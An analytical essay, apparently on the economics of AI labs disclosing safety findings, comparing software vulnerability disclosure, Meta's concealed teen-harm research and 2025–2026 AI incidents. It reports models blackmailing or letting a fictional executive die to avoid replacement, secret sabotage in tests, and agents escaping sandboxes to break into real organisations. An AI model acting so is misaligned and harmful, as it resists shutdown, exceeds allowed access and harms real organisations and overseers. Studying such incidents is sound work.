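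Researchers need to know when the public first heard of a flaw, because they will miss the share-price reaction if they look at the wrong day. Official databases do not always record that date, so *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, a later share-price study based on the US National Vulnerability Database, had to estimate it. The study also cites earlier work in which only 4% of reported data breaches led to litigation in federal courts, so a fall in share price is one of the few ways poor security might cost a vendor money.

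An event study can't separate the loss caused by a flaw from the loss caused by announcing it. When a vendor announces a vulnerability, investors learn of a flaw they might otherwise have learned about later from a hacker. The disclosure penalty is the loss on announcement minus the loss the company could have expected from staying silent. Telang and Wattal's 0.6% loss is therefore closer to an upper limit on the average penalty than to an estimate of it.

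So far this method is hard to apply to the labs at the centre of the AI debate. Anthropic has only just published the filing for its share sale. Google and Meta have share prices, but one safety finding is a small part of the news about either company. If Anthropic's shares begin trading, researchers could compare its returns after each system card with those of its listed rivals, but investors would be reacting to the model's abilities as well as its faults.

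The software industry also had a long time to get used to disclosure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how security researchers spent decades pushing back against companies that wanted to hide how their systems worked. They mainly argued that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and that publication lets other designers avoid the same mistake. Coordinated disclosure is now common practice. The finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Some companies pay outsiders to find flaws.

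Customers now expect software vendors to announce vulnerabilities. AI developers do not yet have the protection of that expectation, and Hall and colleagues note that unclear policies still leave outside researchers of AI at risk. They also think the public may need institutions that make technology trustworthy even where market demand for transparency seems to be lacking. If that demand is lacking, AI labs should not count on customers to reward disclosure.

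### What Meta knew about teenagers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known recent case of a technology company studying its own product's harms. For at least three years before September 2021, its researchers used focus groups, diary studies and large surveys to study how Instagram affected young people. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, the researchers wrote in a 2019 presentation that "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." They also found that, of the teenagers who said they had thought about suicide, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States blamed Instagram.

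Meta did not publish this research, and its executives' public statements were much milder than its findings. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a congressional hearing in March 2021 that he believed the company had studied Instagram's effects on children. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said research suggested that the app's effect on teenagers' mental health was "quite small".

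That September, Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal*. She testified before a Senate subcommittee in October, and the subcommittee's two senior members introduced the Kids Online Safety Act early the next year. A coalition of state attorneys general began an investigation after the press reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), and 29 states sued Meta in 2023.

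Meta reasonably objected to how others read the leaked figures. They came from teenagers' own accounts of what had made them feel worse, which can't establish the cause, and some percentages applied only to teenagers who were already struggling. But by keeping the research private, Meta had given up the chance to explain these limits first. The public saw the findings as secrets the company had kept, which made its later explanations sound like excuses.

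Other accounts suggest that Meta responded to the leak by tightening control of its research. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had steered and suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Documents that they and other employees gave to Congress described lawyers screening and editing such studies after Haugen's disclosures. Meta rejected the accusations. Court filings made public that November described a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta stopped the project and buried the result, while Meta said the study's method was flawed.

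If the former researchers are right, Meta responded to the leak by doing less research, or at least by keeping fewer records. That would fit the economic models, which predict an incentive not to test, although a company's lawyers might also have good reasons to review research on children. Involving lawyers is also attractive because attorney-client privilege can keep communications with them out of court. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge in the states' case raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege when she approved the settlement in August 2026.

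### What the courts punished

Four legal outcomes in 2026 show that the law can treat Meta's knowledge in very different ways. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. State officials argued that Meta had ignored internal warnings, and Meta said that it discloses risks (Thubron, *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial, finds Meta liable*).

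A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and concluded that they had known of the dangers to minors but had not adequately warned users. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and has since appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

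In August, a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that states have also used against polluters and opioid makers. He ordered the company to pay $567 million, including $420 million to treat the harm, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

Later that month, in the second week of trial, Meta settled the states' case for up to $17 billion over ten years. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. Meta denied the states' allegations.

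The last column of this table gives my judgement of whether Meta would have been better off in each case if it had published its research when it was done.

| Outcome in 2026 | What the case was about | Would publishing the research have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, $375 million | Misleading the public about safety | Probably, because the public would have known what Meta knew |
| Los Angeles jury, $6 million, 70% of it from Meta | Negligent design and failure to warn | Partly, because publication can serve as a warning but does not repair a design |
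| New Mexico judge, $567 million | Public nuisance | Hardly, because the case turned on the harm to young people |
| States' settlement, up to $17 billion | Alleged addictive design, concealed risks and collection of children's data | Partly, because it would have weakened only the claim of concealment |

Concealment hurt Meta most clearly where the states accused it of deception. They confronted Mosseri with his public praise for "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). The figure would have done little damage if Meta had published it or had never boasted about the feature.

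The case that doing the research harmed Meta rests largely on the Los Angeles trial. Hindustan Times reports that most of the internal documents shown to the jury concerned Meta, and connects this with the jury's decision to assign 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to YouTube. A company that does fewer studies might leave less for a plaintiff to find. But the jury still found YouTube liable, and it may have thought that Instagram had done the woman more harm. Many of the damaging documents were also not safety research. One was about business strategy and included the line "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Meta would have had to explain that document even if it had never studied anyone's mental health.

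Meta may still have gained financially by withholding its research. Even if it pays the full $17 billion, that comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". Nobody knows how many users or advertisers Meta would have lost by publishing the research in 2019, so nobody can say whether it lost more by hiding it. Thousands of other cases against social media companies remain, and the final cost could be much higher.

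Companies can also keep internal documents private by paying to settle. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled a later Los Angeles case before its trial opened, and AFP's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that this kept executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Such documents are therefore less certain to come out in court than the Meta trials might suggest.

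Of these lessons, the one about deception applies best to AI developers. A lab that advertises a model as safe for children while its unpublished tests show otherwise would be in much the same position as Meta. Its staff can leak the tests and a court can order the lab to hand them over, so even faults that no outsider could find by using the model are more likely to be exposed. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, and National Law Review advises every platform operator to take note, because state attorneys general can now enforce Meta's marketing claims directly. A lab could face similar trouble over a misleading reassurance in a system card.

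The comparison with Meta is weaker for tests of deception or blackmail in invented settings. Meta's researchers were studying millions of real teenagers, some of whom could later sue, whereas a model that blackmails a fictional engineer has injured nobody. But if a similar model later harms a real person, the earlier test becomes evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Publishing the test would help the developer rebut a claim that it hid the danger, but would not excuse releasing the model without adequate safeguards.

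Courts have begun to apply this reasoning to chatbots. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to stop children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. A year earlier, Reuters had reported that internal Meta documents showed its chatbots could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

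## What followed when AI labs disclosed, delayed or were exposed

News outlets were still running headlines about three paragraphs in the Claude Opus 4 system card a year after Anthropic published it in May 2025. The paragraphs describe a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

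The figure people remember is 84%, which is how often the model attempted blackmail when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. In both versions, Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision, it strongly preferred them. Because the test removed those alternatives, a customer can't use the 84% figure to estimate how likely Claude is to blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

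A headline has room for perhaps one of these conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included the most important one, that the blackmail happened in simulations. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) included none, and PC Gamer's headline gave the 84% without its condition, though the article included it. The articles were often fairer than their headlines. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had only two real choices.

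The attention each finding got did not match its seriousness. Early versions of Opus 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if a user prompted them to. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found that an early version schemed so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this to the model's willingness to obey harmful instructions, which it says it largely fixed, partly by restoring training data it had left out by accident. Nolan reported all this, but well below the blackmail. A model that helps users plan attacks is surely the more practical danger, but a test involving adultery and blackmail makes a better story. Investors seem to punish software vendors more for severe flaws, so a vendor can guess roughly what an announcement will cost it. An AI lab will find this much harder if the reaction depends on the storyline of the test.

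Labs that published late or not at all were also criticised. Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had drawn complaints over delayed or missing cards. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and Goldman reports that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". But these complaints were about documentation, and they appeared as background in articles about Claude's behaviour. An executive choosing between the two kinds of bad press would probably prefer Google's. Goldman also reports that OpenAI opened a public Safety Evaluations Hub that same month, so rivals faced some pressure to disclose as well.

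### Sixteen models

Readers who blamed Claude for the blackmail could not tell whether another company's model would have done the same until June 2025, when Anthropic put 16 models from several developers through similar tests. The rates below come from Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025), NDTV and iAfrica.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted blackmail |
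|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

The researchers adjusted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had misunderstood the original, so the low rates at the bottom of the table are not directly comparable with the high ones. Nolan described DeepSeek's 79% as the lowest rate, but the adapted tests produced lower ones. The figures also depend on the script. Opus 4's rate was 84% when the intended victim was an engineer and 96% in the new test, where the intended victim was an executive.

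The researchers concluded that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach". Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also published figures showing its own model tied for the worst rate, and released the method so others could repeat the work.

This time the coverage did spread the blame. The headline in Harvey (2025), *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, overstated the results, and Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* named no company. Elon Musk responded with "Yikes", although his own company's Grok had attempted blackmail in four runs out of five.

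The two episodes, a month apart, suggest that the form of a disclosure affects who suffers for it. A system card covers one company's models, so readers naturally attribute each fault in it to that company. A study of 16 models lets readers compare companies. A lab worried about a disclosure penalty could reduce it by testing its rivals' models too, although the results could also help a rival that did better, as o4-mini's 1% could have helped OpenAI.

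### The story returns

The June study included a harsher scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived". The models could let the fictional executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most did so in some runs when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's.

Six months later Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussed this research at the Sydney Dialogue, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology policy summit, on 4 and 5 December 2025. When asked whether the model had been ready to kill someone, she said yes. On 11 February 2026 an account on X posted a clip of the exchange, labelled it "BREAKING" and claimed she had "just revealed" the finding. NDTV (2026) called it a bombshell under a headline about Claude threatening blackmail and murder. Lower down, the article mentioned that the study had covered 16 models and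 found similar behaviour in several. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* was more careful and stressed that everything had happened in controlled experiments.

By then the finding had been public for eight months, since June. Its age didn't protect Anthropic, because most people who saw the clip were presumably hearing of the test for the first time. Economists have suggested that information becomes less damaging to disclose as it ages, but that depends on people having already heard it. The clip also undid the effect of the comparison, because McGregor worked for Anthropic and was talking only about its model. McGregor's honest one-word answer came without the paper's caveats, and it probably did more harm to Claude's reputation that week than the paper did.

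In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had attempted blackmail in this evaluation. The company now thinks that the behaviour came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and that later training failed to remove it. The researchers first trained the model on examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the test, but this cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They did equally well with a much smaller set of examples in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma.

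A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Anthropic explains, a developer can train a model to pass that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely attempted blackmail in tests after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. Anthropic also concedes that its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic action by Claude in some circumstances.

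When Anthropic explained in May 2026 how it had fixed Claude's blackmail behaviour, the coverage reminded readers of the flaw. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* and Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* both led with the blackmail, and Heise's full headline asked why Claude had "blackmailed software developers", although the developers were fictional. The Next Web (2026) argued that the model's lack of any real motive would be little comfort to a victim. Share-price studies suggest that a software vendor's shares fall less if a patch is ready when a flaw becomes public. Anthropic had no fix ready in May 2025, and the first model with a perfect score on the blackmail test, Haiku 4.5, came out about five months later. Still, Anthropic can now give buyers who ask about blackmail a before-and-after figure, which a lab that never measured the problem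 could not do.

Publication has also caused a technical problem. According to the system card, an early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's earlier papers, probably because its training data included transcripts that the company had released. Anthropic says it largely eliminated the problem. It now also blames the original blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil, so it may need to filter articles about Claude's blackmail out of the training data for Claude's successors. Any lab that trains on the same text has this problem, even if it publishes nothing.

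The pattern continued in July 2026, when *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described new simulated failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, a Google model often sabotaged a project in secret, while the Claude models that interfered told the team what they had done. The researchers warn that the results do not rank the models, because they looked harder for failures in some than in others. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) named Claude in its headline.

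It had a legitimate reason. In a different simulation, Claude had helped an employee leak evidence of a safety problem after the chief executive told it he had decided to proceed. The fictional chief executive was named Dario Amodei, like Anthropic's real one. Anthropic's 14,000-word post did not mention this, and the Bureau found it in the transcripts the researchers had published. Releasing transcripts lets outsiders check a lab's claims, but the lab can't choose which details interest them.

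### Break-ins at real organisations

Those tests harmed no one, but in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations during the companies' own evaluations. The public learned of each case in a different way.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and said so publicly the next day. The agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. The attack was already public, but OpenAI could have kept quiet about its part in it.

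Anthropic then looked for similar cases of its own. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

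In each case the models were playing a game in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

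Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It argued that its models had walked through an open door, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. That distinction matters a great deal to engineers, but probably less to the company whose database Claude entered. Nolan (2026) nevertheless wrote that Claude "broke out" of its testing environment. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used the word "hacked", while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained the misunderstanding with the testing partner.

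All three reports mentioned OpenAI, so Anthropic did not bear the blame alone as it had in May 2025. OpenAI's disclosure had also made silence from other labs more suspicious, as Dye's model would predict, which gave Anthropic more reason to look for incidents of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described new monitoring and reported further configuration errors that models had used, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in environments built by the same partner.

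### The Medicare email

OpenAI's own review after the Hugging Face attack found that on 18 June one of its unreleased models had gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

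SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised to Australians and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry. At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. This is a reasonable motive, since a mistaken warning to a government can also do damage. But he accepted that waiting had been the wrong decision and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

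Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data in at least five federal and state government websites. The government is reviewing whether the Medicare breach was illegal and is considering making companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome. OpenAI caused only some of the delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

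| Incident | When the lab knew | When others were told | Who told them | Official consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | US Senate investigation; federal inquiry covers OpenAI |
| Claude models breach three organisations | 23–24 July | 27 July (the organisations), 30 July (the public) | Anthropic | Evidence at the Sydney hearing; federal inquiry covers Anthropic |
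| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | August | 10 September (the government), later in September (the public) | OpenAI, then the prime minister | Task force, Sydney hearing, review of possible law-breaking |

Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face had already announced. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

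Anthropic told the affected organisations within four days of starting its review, and no official seems to have singled it out as Australia singled out OpenAI. The table cannot show that prompt disclosure made the difference, because the victims differed as well as the delays. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of private organisations that it did not name, and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. OpenAI's models had entered the systems of an institution that Australians prize, so Albanese would have had reason to be angry even if OpenAI had called him in August.

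Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had never sent its email. If so, OpenAI might have avoided the task force, the apology and the hearing by staying silent. That is close to a disclosure penalty, though Australian officials objected to the breach and the delay, and nobody objected to the disclosure itself. Two of the organisations that Claude attacked had not noticed the attacks either. A cynic could conclude that a lab should tell a victim at once or not at all, and that OpenAI's late disclosure was the worst option.

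Staying silent, as the cynic advises, becomes riskier as incidents accumulate. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If a lab kept 100 incidents secret and each had a 3% chance of coming out, independently of the others, the chance of at least one coming out would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Investigators who found one would then be likely to ask about the rest. Real incidents are not independent, but most leave records with the victim and are known to staff at the lab, so it would have been hard to keep them all secret.

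Finding such incidents is also expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for them. A lab that never searched would save that money and have nothing to report, even if reporting were mandatory, as Australia is considering.

The available poll was taken too early to show how the affair affected public opinion of OpenAI. In a JWS Research survey in August, before Australians knew of the breaches, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A later poll could be compared with these figures, but a fall in support for AI would not by itself show whether OpenAI had lost more support than its rivals.

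### Whether customers minded

Business customers had more practical questions after July. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, told its clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The firm meant this as guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents in general. Clients who took it as general guidance would tighten their controls on every vendor's agents, including those of vendors that had disclosed nothing.

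Anthropic's sales show no obvious sign of a penalty. In a discussion with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which Versolexis transcribed, Amodei said revenue had grown from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025, the year of the blackmail headlines. A single source told Reuters that the company's run rate, its current revenue scaled to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

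App downloads provide a second, weaker piece of evidence. The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* mentions reports, without giving figures, that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helped Claude overtake ChatGPT in app downloads in March 2026. The journalist Jack Poulson, whom the magazine interviewed, suspected that the dispute was partly a marketing strategy. The dispute was over what the government could use Claude for, so people who downloaded the app in support of Anthropic were rewarding a usage restriction and may not have known about the company's system cards.

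Growth on this scale can hide a loss. If the blackmail headlines cost Anthropic a tenth of the revenue it would otherwise have had in 2025, it would have earned about $11.1 billion without them instead of $10 billion. That $1.1 billion difference would exceed the company's entire 2024 revenue, but the accounts would show only a tenfold increase.

Timing can't separate the causes either, because Anthropic published the system card together with a better product. Nolan's report on the blackmail test also noted that the new Claude models had beaten OpenAI's latest on a software engineering benchmark. A customer who signed up that week might have disliked the blackmail but wanted the coding ability more. The publicity may even have helped, by introducing Claude to buyers who had never heard of it and by showing that the model was good at planning. The growth is therefore compatible with a sizeable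 loss of business from the disclosure, no loss, or a net gain.

Individual purchasing decisions would be better evidence. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, and the same system card described Sonnet as much more robustly aligned. A researcher could check whether buyers testing both models in May 2025 moved towards Sonnet after the headlines, but the models also differed in ability, which would make the result harder to interpret. Anthropic's sales staff may have a clearer idea, because they would know how often customers raised the blackmail test and whether those customers bought Claude anyway.

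## Safety staff as a risk and as an asset

If a developer employed nobody to run tests like the Claude blackmail scenario, it would have no such results to publish and fewer headlines to explain. Safety researchers can also embarrass an employer by resigning, since they know the technology well enough for the public to believe them. Many also belong to a small community with well-known funders, which gives the company's opponents something to investigate.

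An executive who cared only about reputation might therefore want fewer safety researchers. Having fewer would help only if they caused more trouble than other employees and the company could do without their other contributions.

### Resignations from OpenAI

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left the same week, had led the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. When OpenAI set up the team, it promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

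OpenAI's safety staff was small for a company of well over a thousand people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI and only about 16 remained. A smaller team would probably not have prevented Leike's resignation, since he was complaining that his team got too few resources. OpenAI could have avoided the resignation by having no such team, but it had announced the team prominently and presumably wanted the credit.

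OpenAI's attempt to control what former staff could say made matters worse. Under its exit papers, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and OpenAI dropped them.

In December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid complaints that the company had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about AI and jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for its employer. OpenAI said it had widened the team's scope, and Jason Kwon told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Because these researchers studied the economy, OpenAI could have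 faced this story even if it had no safety teams.

### Resignations from Anthropic

Public resignations do not seem to rise with the number of safety staff. Anthropic has enough safety staff to fill separate teams for alignment science, oversight, safeguards and national security testing, yet Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account based on *The Wall Street Journal*, described a departure in September 2026 as one of the first from Anthropic over AI safety. It also noted that several researchers had left OpenAI and other companies with similar concerns.

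Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned that February to pursue poetry. *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, an article in the hostile newsletter Armageddon Prose, presented his resignation letter as a protest against sacrificing safety for a competitive edge. The passages it quotes are vaguer. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and that staff faced pressure to set aside "what matters most", but he gave no example. Anthropic would have avoided this letter if it had no safeguards team, but the letter gave critics little to use.

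Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September got far more attention than Leike's. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received, which implies about 6 million for Leike's.

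Yet Coxon switched to safety research only a week before resigning, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he specialised in pretraining, the first stage of training, and that former colleagues did not know him as especially vocal about safety. Cutting the safety teams would therefore not have kept him out of the company.

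Coxon said he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for caution. A company with that reputation will attract some people who resign when they decide it is not cautious enough. But Coxon accused both companies, so he might well have resigned from OpenAI if he had stayed there.

A warning from an unknown former employee is harder for a company to dismiss once its own managers have agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on oversight there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building AI partly because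 of commercial incentives.

Anthropic might have avoided these endorsements if it had employed fewer safety researchers, but OpenAI did not avoid them either. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which independently assesses AI risks. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he had meant to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more at once. He thought competition pushed every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and he wanted the public to know what was happening inside these companies. Anthropic would not have faced his departure if it had never hired him, but a company with a smaller safety team would have been more vulnerable to his criticism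 about underinvestment.

Some invented figures show why cutting safety staff is a poor way to prevent public resignations. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, each with a 1% chance of resigning in public protest in a given year, and 2,900 other employees, each with a 0.1% chance. It should expect 1 such resignation a year from the safety team and 2.9 from everyone else. Although safety researchers are ten times as likely to resign in protest, abolishing their team would remove only about a quarter of the expected resignations, and could itself provoke others.

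The number of safety staff who leave matters, but so does what they can truthfully say. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what would happen as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months, before any of his equity vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to speak well of the company. Leike, by contrast, had a specific complaint about how OpenAI treated his team. Supporting safety staff well may therefore protect a company, because those who leave have less to reveal.

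Dario Amodei made use of this by telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible developer, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. His summary was generous to Anthropic, because Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly.

### How officials responded to Coxon

Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference two days after the posts that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about AI. It also quotes him on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, saying he wanted to use software "for all lawful purposes", which is a complaint about usage restrictions. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk months before Coxon drew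 public attention.

On 15 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael spoke with Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, about AI safety. The Pentagon said afterwards that its stance on Anthropic "has not changed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. If the resignation had done much harm to Anthropic's standing with the administration, we might expect to have seen signs of it at this meeting.

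President Trump did react angrily that week, calling fears about AI "a hoax". But The Straits Times links his reaction to an essay Amodei had published on 12 September, which called for regulation and slower development. Coxon may have contributed indirectly, since his posts had drawn much attention to the subject. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public interest in AI risk surging after his announcement and rising further when chief executives called for a slowdown. Even so, the president was objecting to a policy opinion that Amodei had chosen to publish, and Amodei had already signed a similar statement in July.

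Other reactions applied to the whole industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would bind even developers with no safety staff. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

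The effect of the resignation on public opinion is hard to isolate because other events that week also gave people reasons to lose confidence in AI developers. The day after Coxon's posts, Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in at a real organisation. Two days later, researchers said that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*).

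### Friends, funders and former employers

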